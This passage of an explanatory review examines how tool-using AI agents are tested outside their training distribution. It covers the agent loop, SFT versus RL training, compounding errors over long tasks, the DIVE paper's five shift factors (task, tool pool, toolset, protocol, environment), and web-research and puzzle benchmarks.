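# Testing tool-using AI agents outside their training distribution: new tasks, new tools, new tool combinations, new protocols and stateful environments

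## Tool-using agents and what counts as out of distribution

A tool-using agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling external functions and reading what they return. These functions, or tools, may search the web, run code, look up a patient's record or edit a file. Developers train an agent on one set of tasks and tools, and people then use it on others. A test is out of distribution (OOD) for an agent when it differs in kind from its model's training data. Researchers run such tests to find out how much of an agent's skill carries over to new conditions.

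### The agent loop

Suppose someone asks an agent whether the library nearest the central station has *Middlemarch* in, and how late it is open today. Along with the request, the model receives a list of tools. Each entry gives a name, a description and the parameters that a call must fill in:

- `find_branch` lists the library branches near a place, with distances. Parameter: `place`.
- `check_catalogue` reports how many copies of a book a branch has. Parameters: `title`, `branch_id`.
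- `opening_hours` gives a branch's hours on a date. Parameters: `branch_id`, `date`.

A successful run might go like this:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the nearest branch. | `find_branch("central station")` | B7, Harbour Street, 300 m; B2, Mill Lane, 1.4 km |
| 2 | B7 is nearer. Look for the book there. | `check_catalogue("Middlemarch", "B7")` | 1 copy, on shelf |
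| 3 | Now the closing time. | `opening_hours("B7", "today")` | 09:00–18:00 |

The agent then answers that Harbour Street has a copy on the shelf and closes at six. The model only writes text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, finds the tool call in that text, runs it, and adds the result to what the model reads next. In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trace this cycle of thought, action and observation to ReAct, a prompting method from 2022.

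*DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating training tasks for agents, represents the record of a run as a trajectory, τ = (r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₙ, aₙ, oₙ), where r is a thought, a an action and o an observation. At step t the agent has a history, hₜ = (q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), which starts with the request q. The policy π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the model assigns to each possible next action, given that history. Real trajectories can be much longer than the library example. One medical task in *DIVE* offers the agent 40 tools, and in the recorded run the agent makes 44 calls to 14 of them.

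The format of a tool call is set by convention. In structured function calling, the developer describes each tool in a fixed machine-readable format, and the model replies with an object, also in a fixed format, that names one tool and supplies its arguments. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026), standardises how AI applications connect to the outside systems that offer tools. Under MCP, an application sends `tools/list` to learn which tools a server has and `tools/call` to use one, according to the glossary of the software company Zuplo. For example, the sample call in the protocol's July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) names a tool called `search` and passes it the word "otters".

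### Learning from recordings and learning from results

Developers mostly train agents in two ways, often one after the other. One is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses recorded trajectories and trains the model to make each recorded action more probable given the history before it. Chen and colleagues had a larger model attempt their tasks and kept only the runs whose final answer matched a reference answer, which left 48,000 trajectories to imitate.

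In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task itself, without a recording to imitate. A program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward in *DIVE* is R = α·R_format + R_correct, where R_format penalises invalid tool calls and R_correct depends on whether the final answer is right. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task, so a task provides no training signal about correctness if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Chen and colleagues therefore kept tasks that the model solved between one and five times in eight tries. They also ran SFT first, because a model that starts RL without it is slow to learn the format of a tool call. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) gives this reason for tool use in chemistry.

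SFT and RL agents plausibly differ in how well they cope with change. SFT uses recorded trajectories from successful runs. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that an SFT agent therefore sees almost no error messages or puzzling results, and may learn to continue with a plan whatever its tools return. An RL agent encounters its own failures during training and loses reward when it ignores them. In their OpenAgent sandbox experiments, both kinds of agent performed worse under changed conditions, and the SFT agent usually declined more. Outside tool use, *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Chu and colleagues on a card game and a navigation task, in which SFT tended to memorise its training data and RL tended to generalise.

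For tool calling, though, RL's measured advantage over SFT outside the training distribution can be tiny. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, trained six sizes of the Qwen3 model on three public datasets of tool calls and tested every trained model on all three. On the dataset used for training, SFT was best in 15 of 18 settings. On the other datasets, RL was best in 29 of 54 settings, SFT in 19, and a combination of both in 6. RL's average lead over SFT on those other datasets was less than one point.

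That result undercuts the broader claim that RL generalises better simply because it is RL, but it does not quite refute the argument about error messages. The study's RL reward and its test both compared the model's calls with a reference list. The model never ran a tool and read its output, so neither method could learn from a failed call.

### Why one mistake spreads

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distributions that training and test data come from. The textbook example is a classifier, a program that assigns labels to inputs. A classifier trained on daytime photographs will probably do worse on photographs taken at night, but mislabeling one photograph does not make the next one harder to label.

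When an agent makes an error at one step, the error can affect every later step. Suppose the library agent misreads its first result and takes B2 for the nearer branch. The next two calls run without any error and return true facts about the wrong library, so the final answer is fluent but incorrect. Lv and colleagues call such shifts "cascading" because an altered observation enters the history and conditions every decision after it. The tester may have changed only the layout of the branch list, but by the third step the agent is working from a history that the tester didn't write and the training data didn't contain.

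If a task needs 20 steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failed step fails the task, the chance of completing the task is p²⁰.

| Success per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 97% | 97% | 86% | 54% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 36% |

If an unfamiliar tool lowers per-step reliability from 99% to 95%, the success rate falls by 4 points on a benchmark of single calls and by 46 points on a benchmark of 20-step tasks, even though the shift is equally severe in both. A larger drop on one benchmark than on another is therefore weak evidence of a larger shift, unless the tasks are about equally long.

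The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states these assumptions explicitly and shows that real models break at least the first two. Its test is designed to require neither knowledge nor planning. The model gets a dictionary that pairs words with numbers, the experimenters name one word per turn, and the model keeps a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of those that answered without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped further, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason at length before answering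 were largely unaffected by the planted errors.

Failed tool calls have a similar but smaller effect. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent operates through text. In ordinary runs of one model, success was 40.1% when the history contained no failed actions and 6.7% when failures made up at least 40% of it. Much of that gap could reflect hard tasks, which produce both more errors and fewer successes. So the researchers stopped runs partway, inserted one to three failed calls without changing the household or the number of moves left, and let the agent continue. The failed calls lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than harmless text of the same length did, a small part of the 33.4-point gap in ordinary runs.

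Agents can also recover from errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) documents agents that notice and repair their own mistakes. Complete recovery is associated with a higher task completion rate, while partial recovery is associated with about the same rate as no recovery. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the importance of recovery with a toy model in which an agent errs on 3% of steps and, once it has erred, has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. Its chance of lasting 100 steps is about 0.1 if it never repairs an error and about 0.6 if it repairs errors at a rate of 25% per step.

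The same authors had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failures, we cannot use it to estimate how often agents recover. The results do suggest that these runs failed more because agents did not use the evidence they had than because evidence was missing.

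Success rates on tasks of different lengths might be used to estimate an agent's reliability at each step. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human working time, which would give its success rate a half-life. Ord withdrew the idea in 2026, concluding that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success curves cannot establish whether the risk falls in this way. If half of all tasks carry a 10% risk per minute and the other half carry a 1% risk, nearly all the runs still going after half an hour are on the easier tasks, so the average risk appears to fall even though the risk within each task stays constant.

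Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models. In each, performance on the same opening steps was worse when the full task was twice as long. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. Whatever the cause, p can vary with the task even when the model and tool stay the same. The table above is therefore useful as a warning about how to compare scores, but it should not be used to predict them.

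### A relation between training data and a test

*Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines generalisation relative to the data that developers used to fine-tune an agent. Its example is an agent trained only on the booking pages of one airline, Delta, that must then use those of another, Frontier. If the agent had been trained only on Frontier's pages, Delta's would be the unfamiliar ones. Calling a benchmark "out of distribution" is therefore incomplete without specifying the fine-tuning data it is being compared with.

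In results from Laskar and colleagues, the smallest model scores 66.0% on a test drawn from the xLAM dataset with no extra training. The same model scores 85.6% on that test after SFT on other xLAM examples, but 45.5% after SFT on a different dataset, Glaive. The likely reason is that more than half of the xLAM examples require several calls at once and none of the Glaive examples do. Glaive training does not lower the largest model's score, which is 80.5% with it and 78.3% without it. The same mismatch between training data and test can therefore lower one model's score without lowering another's.

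A model's training data includes both its fine-tuning data and the enormous body of text it learned from earlier, in pretraining. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that pretraining may already have included the test material, or something close to it. A change in score then reflects the distance between the test and everything the model has learned from. Outsiders often cannot measure that distance for large models because, as *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) notes, the training data are often not public. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, estimated the overlap between its material and the training corpora of open models before calling the material out of distribution, but had to argue indirectly for closed models.

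Chen and colleagues describe benchmarks by five factors (tasks, tool pool, toolset, protocol and environment) and define a shift in each relative to *DIVE*'s own training data. But they list results for models from Google and Anthropic beside their own, on the same benchmarks and under the same headings. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for an agent to fix, differs from the *DIVE* data on four of the five factors. Only Google can check whether it differs from Gemini-3-Pro's training data on any of them.

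## The five factors and how a benchmark is labelled with them

*DIVE* labels each benchmark by comparing it with the data that Chen and colleagues generated to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters.

### The training data behind the labels

The training pool holds 373 tools in five domains: 169 for finance, 89 for medicine, 61 for biology, 50 for academic literature, and 4 general ones that search the web, browse pages and run code. Four-fifths of the tools fetch information, such as a share price or a drug's official name. The rest compute something, such as the protein that a DNA sequence codes for.

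Each task has its own toolset of 15 to 50 tools, which a program draws at random from those that suit the subject. The 48,000 runs that the model imitated contain 46,398 different toolsets.

Chen and colleagues generated questions from tool results, whereas generators that work with real tools typically write a question first and then check whether the tools can answer it. A larger model started from a topic, such as the drug erlotinib, called tools and collected the results. It then wrote a question whose answer was in those results, and repeated the cycle twice to make the question harder. To answer one finished question, the agent must find the title of a recent paper by a Stanford computer scientist who has exactly 260 publications with at least ten citations each and whose most cited work dates from 1981. The agent has 26 tools for searching scholarly databases, and the recorded run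 contains 50 calls to 9 of them.

A typical training task is therefore a long chain of lookups that ends in a short factual answer. The model makes every call as a structured function call in OpenAI's format. The environment is stateless, meaning that no call changes what a later call returns, although the tools are live, so a share price may differ from one day to the next.

### The definitions

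The table below defines the five factors, with examples from the previous section's library agent. Suppose its developers trained it on generated questions about books, and the tool pool also included `bus_times`, which they never offered together with `check_catalogue`.

| Factor | What it covers | A shift means | In the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The requests that users make | The requests come from outside *DIVE*'s generator | Readers' own questions replace the generated ones |
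| Tool pool | All the tools in the benchmark | Some of the tools are new | A `find_audiobook` tool appears |
| Toolset | The tools on offer for one task | The combination is new | A task offers `bus_times` and `check_catalogue` together |
| Protocol | The format of a tool call | The format is not OpenAI-style function calling | The agent has to write `GET /branches/B7/hours` |
| Environment | The system in which the calls run | Calls change what later calls return | `check_catalogue` reserves the copy it finds, so a second check reports none |

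The labels are consistent only if a "new" toolset is one that the training procedure would not have produced, not just one that didn't occur in training. Chen and colleagues built an in-distribution test, DIVE-Eval, from 800 further tasks, each with a toolset that did not occur in training. This was almost unavoidable, since the 50 academic tools alone allow about 120 trillion different sets of 26. Read literally, the definition would give DIVE-Eval a toolset shift, yet its label lists no shifts. Similarly, DIVE-Eval's questions are new but don't count as a task shift, because they come from the same generator as the training questions.

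### The labels

Chen and colleagues use ten benchmarks in three tiers. L1 is the in-distribution test, L2 has new tasks with general tools, and L3 has new tasks with specialised tools.

| Tier | Benchmark | Tools | Task | Pool | Toolset | Protocol | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | DIVE-Eval | 384 general and expert tools | – | – | – | – | – |
| L2 | GAIA, HLE, BrowseComp, Xbench-DeepSearch | Search, browse | shift | – | shift | – | – |
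| L2 | FinSearchComp (Global) | Search, browse, run code | shift | – | shift | – | – |
| L3 | Finance Agent Benchmark | EDGAR, web, parse, retrieve | shift | shift | shift | – | – |
| L3 | SWE-bench Verified | Command line, search, editor, finish | shift | shift | shift | – | shift |
| L3 | Toolathlon | 604 tools from 32 applications | shift | shift | shift | – | shift |
| L3 | MedAgentBench | Read from and write to patient records, finish | shift | shift | shift | shift | shift |

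The figure of 384 tools for DIVE-Eval is probably a slip. According to the paper's text, DIVE-Eval uses the same 373 tools as the training data, and the paper's tally by domain also comes to 373. Eleven extra tools would mean that DIVE-Eval had an unseen pool and was not fully in distribution.

Toolathlon has no protocol shift, although its tools come from MCP applications. The protocol factor concerns only the text the model writes, and in Toolathlon the model still writes OpenAI-style function calls. MCP is used after the model has written the call.

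Each entry is a yes or a no and doesn't show the size of the shift. SWE-bench Verified has four tools for working on code and Toolathlon has 604 for many kinds of applications, but their labels are identical. The tool pool can also shift when the subject is familiar. Finance is the best-covered domain in the training data, but the Finance Agent Benchmark counts as having new tools because its agent searches EDGAR, the American database of company filings, while the training tools for finance use a different data service, Tushare.

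### Two labels step by step

GAIA is a collection of multi-step questions for general assistants, and Chen and colleagues use 103 text-only questions from it. Their generator did not write these questions, so the task factor shifts. The agent's two tools, web search and page browsing, are both in the training pool, so the pool does not shift. The toolset does shift, because every GAIA task offers only these two tools, while every training task offered at least 15. The protocol does not shift, because the agent calls the tools in the format used in training. The environment does not shift either, because reading a web page does not change it. GAIA is therefore labelled as a shift in task and toolset.

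The task half of that label is a plain "shift", which leaves out that the training tasks were partly modelled on benchmarks like GAIA. For each training task, Chen and colleagues showed the generator three to five example questions to vary the form of what it wrote. They drew these from a set of 3,000 questions sampled from 22 existing benchmarks, including GAIA, HLE and BrowseComp. The generator received the questions without answers or recorded runs, so this is far from training on the test.

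The toolset shift might even help the agent, because choosing between two familiar tools is presumably easier than choosing among forty. The label records the change but not its effect on performance.

MedAgentBench places the agent in a simulated system of electronic patient records. The agent sends requests under FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data. A GET request reads a record, a POST request writes to it, and a third action ends the task.

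- **Task:** the requests come from outside *DIVE*'s generator. Training did include medical questions, but they were mostly about the names, classes and codes of drugs and diseases.
- **Tool pool:** none of the 89 medical tools in training opens a patient's record, so the tools are new.
- **Toolset:** a set that contains new tools is itself new.
- **Protocol:** the agent writes HTTP requests, the kind that web browsers send to servers, where in training it wrote function calls.
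- **Environment:** if the agent adds an entry with POST, a later GET can return that entry.

MedAgentBench's five labels are not all independent, because one design decision, exposing the records through raw web requests, causes the pool, toolset and protocol shifts. The environment shift comes from the ability to write to the records. MedAgentBench has five labels and GAIA has two, but nothing in the scheme justifies concluding that MedAgentBench is two and a half times as far from the training data.

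### Which combinations are possible

Five yes-or-no factors give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Any toolset that contains an unseen tool is itself unseen, so a benchmark with a shifted pool also has shifted toolsets, as long as at least one task offers the new tool. This rules out the 2³ = 8 combinations with a shifted pool and unshifted toolsets, leaving 24. A toolset can still be new when all its tools are old, as in GAIA.

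Relative to *DIVE*'s training data, an environment shift also usually comes with a pool shift. An agent can change its environment only through a tool that has effects, and almost all of the 373 training tools only look things up or calculate, so a stateful benchmark will usually include new tools. If it always did, an environment shift would imply a pool shift, which implies a toolset shift, and only 16 combinations would remain. The most likely exception is the code tool. If a tester let it keep files between calls, the environment would become stateful without any new tool.

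Chen and colleagues' benchmarks cover five of the 24 possible combinations, and each adds to the one before:

1. no shift
2. task and toolset
3. task, toolset and pool
4. task, toolset, pool and environment
5. all five

None of the benchmarks shifts only one factor. Task and toolset always shift together, and protocol shifts only in MedAgentBench, where every other factor shifts too. The labels are therefore enough to put the benchmarks in a rough order, but not to determine whether the protocol, for example, caused a low score on MedAgentBench. A benchmark that isolates the protocol would be easy to specify. It could keep DIVE-Eval's tasks and tools but require the agent to write its calls as HTTP requests.

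### Other ways to divide the space

Zhang and colleagues complain in their survey that researchers use the word "generalisable" for very different achievements, such as handling objects in a variety of indoor rooms and shopping and booking travel on a variety of websites. They propose a tree of domains and tasks, with branches such as web → travel → ticket booking, on which each study would mark the region where its agent works well. The tree would add detail to *DIVE*'s task factor, under which finding an obscure web page and repairing software both count simply as a new task. It would not help much with tools, because the survey treats them as a component of the agent.

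*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses three levels: new instructions for familiar tools, new tools from a familiar category, and tools from a new category. The categories are broad subjects such as sports, finance and weather. The second and third levels separate new tools that are close to the familiar ones from those that are more distant, whereas *DIVE* has a single pool shift.

*GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) sorts test cases into a two-by-two grid by whether the question and the correct tool appeared in training. One cell combines an old question with a new tool. For example, the agent might have had to answer a question about restaurants without a suitable tool in training, and the test then supplies one. In *DIVE*'s terms, this shifts the pool and the toolset but not the task. None of Chen and colleagues' benchmarks has this combination.

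*GenTool* and *ToolLLM* also define novelty more loosely than *DIVE*. They count a question as unseen if that exact question was missing from the training data, even if the same generator wrote both. They therefore treat a new question for a familiar tool as a test of generalisation, whereas *DIVE* would call it in distribution. As a result, "unseen tasks" can mean quite different things in different papers.

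Lv and colleagues distinguish shifts in query, action, observation and domain. Their action shift covers new tools, renamed tools and altered call formats, which *DIVE* divides among several factors. Their observation shift is a change in what the tools return, and *DIVE* has no equivalent. A domain shift changes queries, actions and observations together but keeps the structure of the problem, as when an agent that learned to look up addresses has to register patients.

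MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* (2025), a post about training the company's M2 model, lists what can vary in an agent task: the tools and their descriptions, the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request), the user's prompt, the environment, and the tools' responses. *DIVE*, which appeared some months later and lists MiniMax among its authors' affiliations, does not include the system prompt or the tools' responses among its factors.

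### What the five factors leave out

Like the system prompt, the rest of the scaffold is missing from the factors. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) examines why changing an agent's guidance and control can improve its performance without a different model, new facts about the task or new general-purpose tools. MiniMax found that changing the scaffold could make its model perform much worse. Two laboratories could therefore run the same model on SWE-bench Verified, with the same four shifts on the label, and get different scores because their scaffolds differ.

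Users also vary. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, wrote 234 tasks and gave each one seven kinds of user. One user is clear and cooperative. The other six leave out details, bury the request in irrelevant information, refer to things that do not exist, drift to side goals, contradict themselves, or are rude and impatient. All seven versions have the same goal, tools and starting state.

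All 19 models in the study did worse when the user left out details. GPT-5.4, the best of them overall, completed 44.0% of tasks for the ideal user and 24.8% for the vague one. With side goals it completed 41.5%, and with 234 tasks per version, a difference that small from the ideal user could be chance.

A language model produced the vague messages by rewriting the ideal user's, and a further check required that the agent could still infer the missing details from the conversation. An agent that stopped to ask for them could therefore fail the task, although a real user might have been happy to answer. This may explain part of the large drop. Even so, the experiment shows that a benchmark's result can depend heavily on something that *DIVE*'s labels do not cover. The task factor includes users' instructions, but labelling vagueness as a task shift would not distinguish the vague user from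 the clear one, because every benchmark outside L1 already has that label.

Another difficulty is that a user may speak again halfway through a run, but the history hₜ from the previous section can hold only one request.

The tools' results can change while the tools stay the same. Lv and colleagues, for example, replace structured results with tables or raw logs. They also make tools return an error, an empty result, or a message that an identifier is out of date, along with its replacement. In the hardest case, a necessary tool fails permanently and no other tool can replace it, so the agent should tell the user that the task is impossible.

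An agent trained on *DIVE*'s data may be especially unprepared for failures of this kind. Chen and colleagues admitted a tool to their pool only if it passed tests for correct output, consistent responses and the ability to handle simultaneous calls, because unreliable tools would have made the training rewards unreliable too. The agent therefore learned from unusually dependable tools. A benchmark with the same tools but frequent outages would differ from training in a way that matters to any real user, yet its label would be empty.

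Other changes fall under the five factors, but it is unclear under which. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) starts from 13 tools for the simulated household ALFWorld, with names such as `Go` and `Take`. One variant renames them all, so that `Go` becomes `NavigateTo`. A stronger variant also merges several tools into one, with an extra parameter that selects the operation. The paper treats both as changes of protocol. By *DIVE*'s definition, the protocol could be the same throughout, because the agent can express all of these calls as ordinary function calls. An agent trained with `Go` has never encountered a tool called `NavigateTo`, so renaming shifts the pool and the toolset if tools are identified by name, but it shifts nothing if they are identified by what they do.

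## New kinds of task with familiar tools

An agent can know all its tools and still fail because a request requires something it has never practised. This can happen to the library agent with the same three tools as before.

### New wording, new instance, new family

Suppose every training request, like the one for *Middlemarch*, required the agent to find the nearest branch, look for a book there and report the closing time. A test request could differ from these in several ways.

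| Change | Test request | What the agent must do differently |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | "I'm at the central station. Can I still get *Middlemarch* before the library shuts?" | Nothing, once it has understood the request |
| New instance | Does the branch nearest the university have *Dracula*, and how late is it open? | Fill in other values |
| New task family | Which branch within two kilometres has *Middlemarch* and stays open latest? | Check every branch and compare |

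An agent that sticks to its routine will answer the last request wrongly, even though all its calls are valid and the facts it collects are true. It finds the book at Harbour Street and reports that the branch closes at six, but never learns that Mill Lane is open until eight.

The boundaries between new wordings, new instances and new families of task are blurry. A new wording can also remove information, as it did for the vague users in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*. A new instance can turn into a new family partway through. For example, if the nearest branch doesn't have *Dracula*, the agent has to decide whether to try the next one, which its training may never have required.

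*DIVE*'s task factor does not separate these cases because it depends only on where a request comes from. Chen and colleagues do have a finer classification, based on how tool calls fit together, but they apply it to recorded runs, not to benchmarks.

### How calls fit together

The classification is based first on whether the tools in a run only retrieve information, only process it, or do both, and then on which calls use the results of which others.

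| Structure | Definition | In the library |
|---|---|---|
| Single | One call | Get the hours of a branch the user named |
| Independent | No call uses another's result | Get the hours of three branches the user named |
| Chain | Each call uses the result before it | Find the nearest branch, then get its hours |
| Fork | One result feeds several calls | Find the nearest branch, then get its hours and check it for a book |
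| Join | Several results feed one call | Get the hours of two branches, then run code to compare them |
| Complex graph | Some calls combine results, and some results feed several calls | Find all nearby branches, get the hours of each, then run code to compare them |
| Mixed | Anything else | Two separate forks in one run |

The three calls in the original *Middlemarch* run form a fork. The catalogue check and the opening-hours request both used the branch returned by the first call, and neither used the other's result, although the calls came one after another.

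The classification also sorts chains into four ranges of depth (the longest path through the calls) and independent calls into five ranges by number. Each of the last four structures in the table has four ranges of depth and four of width, which gives 16 classes per structure. The total is 1 + 5 + 4 + 4 × 16 = 74 classes, or 222 when each is combined with the three types of tool use.

To see the effect of less varied training data, Chen and colleagues built a second training set, Gen-DR, from web-research questions with only a search tool and a browsing tool. Gen-DR and *DIVE* used the same larger model to produce the runs, the same filter for correct answers and the same number of runs (48,000).

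| | Gen-DR | DIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Tools used | 2 | 373 |
| Average calls per run | 15.2 | 11.1 |
| Different tools per run | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Distinct call sequences | 1,231 | 25,084 |
| Distinct patterns, ignoring tool names | 12,315 | 23,450 |
| Pattern classes, of 222 | 65 | 153 |
| Average benchmark score after SFT | 22.5% | 32.2% |

On average, 39 Gen-DR runs share each sequence of tool calls. This much repetition is avoidable even with only two tools, because 15 calls can follow 2¹⁵ = 32,768 different sequences. The repetition is consistent with Chen and colleagues' criticism that agents trained on such data fall into a rigid loop of searching and browsing.

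The twentyfold difference in sequences still overstates the contrast, because two sequences count as different if a single tool name differs, and *DIVE* has 373 tool names. When sequences are compared only by whether each call retrieves or processes data and which calls use its output, the difference is slightly less than twofold.

The class counts also need careful interpretation, because Gen-DR's two tools can produce only the 74 classes that involve retrieval alone. Gen-DR covers 65 of these (88%). Adding classes with a processing step would require another tool, not just more research questions. At least 79 of *DIVE*'s 153 classes include such a step.

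The comparison therefore changes both tasks and tools, so the ten-point difference in average score cannot be attributed to call patterns alone. Much of the difference comes from benchmarks with specialised tools. On GAIA, HLE, BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch, which are close to what Gen-DR was built for, the two versions score within three points of each other.

Variety is also hard to separate from length. Chen and colleagues compared 4,000 tasks after one, two and three rounds of the generator's cycle. The number of classes rose from 42 to 121 to 165, but the average number of calls more than doubled, from 4.6 to 10.1, and longer runs can contain more patterns. The tasks also became harder. GPT-OSS-120B solved 66.8% of them after one round and 41.2% after three.

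The pattern of tool calls depends on the agent's tools as well as the request. One GAIA question, reproduced in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), asks how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at his record pace. An agent with a code tool might look up the pace and the distance and pass both to a calculation, which is a join. The GAIA agent in *DIVE* has no code tool, so it would make two independent lookups and do the division in its own text.

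### When to stop and how to answer

The agent at Harbour Street stopped too early, but working for too long can also do harm. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing each attempt to end a run with an instruction to keep working, until the run reached a set length. Accuracy generally rose at first and then levelled off or fell, though for some agents it fluctuated or fell from the start. On web-search tasks, the open model Qwen3-235B improved with every increase in run length up to 112,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but showed no measurable gain from the step to 128,000.

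Agents got some tasks right in short runs and wrong in longer ones. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the growing history, which interferes with reasoning that was correct earlier, and partly to chance, because each run started from scratch and could take a different path. The experiment measures the harm from running too long, but not how often agents run too long on their own.

An agent has to recognise a correct answer to stop at the right moment. In the same study, allowing four attempts per task instead of one raised the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt by roughly half. Final answers did not improve as much, because the agents often failed to pick out the correct attempt.

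An agent can also research a question correctly and lose the mark by giving the answer in the wrong form. One question asks how many thousand hours Kipchoge would take to run the distance to the Moon at its closest, keeping up his record pace. At about 21 kilometres an hour, the 356,400 kilometres or so would take about 17,000 hours, so the correct answer is 17, and an agent that writes 17,000 is marked wrong. *GAIA* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes a near-exact comparison with a single correct answer, which can be one or a few words, a number, or a list. A prompt specifies the format, and models at the level of GPT-4 followed it easily. But *Memento* (2025), a paper on an agent that learns from stored experience, criticises exact matching for missing correct answers that are worded differently.

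Training can make this problem worse. In *DIVE*, two models judge each answer and are told to compare the facts and ignore the phrasing, so training does little to teach the agent a strict format. If the agent then loses points under GAIA's scoring, some of the loss may come from the change in grading.

### Five benchmarks of web research

*DIVE*'s L2 tier consists of five benchmarks that ask for short factual answers and let the agent find them with general tools.

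| Benchmark | What it asks | How it marks answers | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 466 questions for a general assistant, some with images, audio or spreadsheets | Near-exact match | 80.3%, Gemini-3-Pro, on 103 text-only questions |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 2,500 expert-level questions from many subjects | A model compares the answer with a reference | 65.0% with tools, Claude Fable 5.1 |
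| BrowseComp | 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find and easy to check | A model compares | 91.5%, GPT-6 Astra |
| xbench-DeepSearch | Multi-step research questions in Chinese | A model compares | 76.0%, Gemini-3-Pro |
| FinSearchComp (Global) | Financial figures from the past: simple lookups (T2) and longer investigations (T3) | A model compares | 70.6% on T2 and 52.4% on T3, Gemini-3-Pro |

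The HLE and BrowseComp scores come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post of September 2026, and predate the models in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The Gemini scores come from Chen and colleagues and are for a 2025 model, so the best current models probably do better on those three benchmarks.

GAIA has three levels of difficulty. According to *AIOS* (2024), a paper on software for running agents, Level 1 questions take at most five steps, Level 2 questions take five to ten and need several tools, and Level 3 questions need long sequences of varied tools. On the June 2025 leaderboard, *Memento*'s system answered 96% of Level 1 questions and 62% of Level 3 questions, with three tries at each question. One Level 1 prompt contains several questions and an instruction not to answer any of them, so an agent that starts by searching for the answers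 has made a mistake.

GAIA scores are also noisy. Because the agent reads live web pages, it can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. With only 103 questions, as in Chen and colleagues' version, a score near 60% has a standard error of up to five points from the choice of questions alone. A difference of three or four points between two agents is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

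Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tests knowledge and reasoning more than tool use. R&D World (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, so it needs no tools for most of the questions it gets right. Tools helped GPT-5.5 more, raising its score from 41.4% to 52.2%. A page on the test, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that when Anthropic tested an earlier model "with tools", the model had web search, page fetching and code execution, and another Claude model graded the answers.

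BrowseComp, by contrast, leaves the best models little room to improve. Gemini-3-Pro had the best score in Chen and colleagues' comparison, at 49.0%, and several models have since passed 90%. Some of the remaining differences come from the scaffold. Claude Mythos 5 scores 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% when several agents share the work, according to R&D World.

*DIVE* gives all five benchmarks the same label, but they measure different things. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are less than a point apart on BrowseComp, but Opus 5 leads by more than six points on HLE. Training on *DIVE*'s data raised Qwen3-8B's score by 11 points on HLE and by 39 on FinSearchComp's simple lookups. Those lookups involve fetching a financial figure from a known date, which is close to what the agent practised. The two gains differ too much for the label alone to predict the effect of training.

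### Puzzles without a familiar plan

Even a hard web-research question has an obvious general plan, which is to keep looking until the answer turns up. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 270 puzzles that resemble escape rooms and have no such familiar plan. The agent starts with a description of the room, some clues, and some of the tools and objects. It has to work out which tool needs which input, and a successful step may reveal more objects.

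A program builds each puzzle backwards. It picks a final tool, then supplies each input that tool needs by connecting a tool or object already in the puzzle or adding a new one, which may need inputs of its own. For example, the final tool might decrypt a message with a key that another tool produces by scrambling a name, and the name might be in a compressed file. The program continues until the puzzle has 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 nodes, where a node is a tool or an object. It then runs the tools in sequence to compute the answer, and a language model writes the story and clues.

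Guo and colleagues call this number the dependency depth, but it is the size of the puzzle, since a 25-node puzzle may contain several shorter paths side by side. They tested 16 models, and people attempted the puzzles under the same conditions. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. For comparison, two rows show what the success rate would be if each node were independently correct 99% or 98% of the time.

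| | 5 nodes | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
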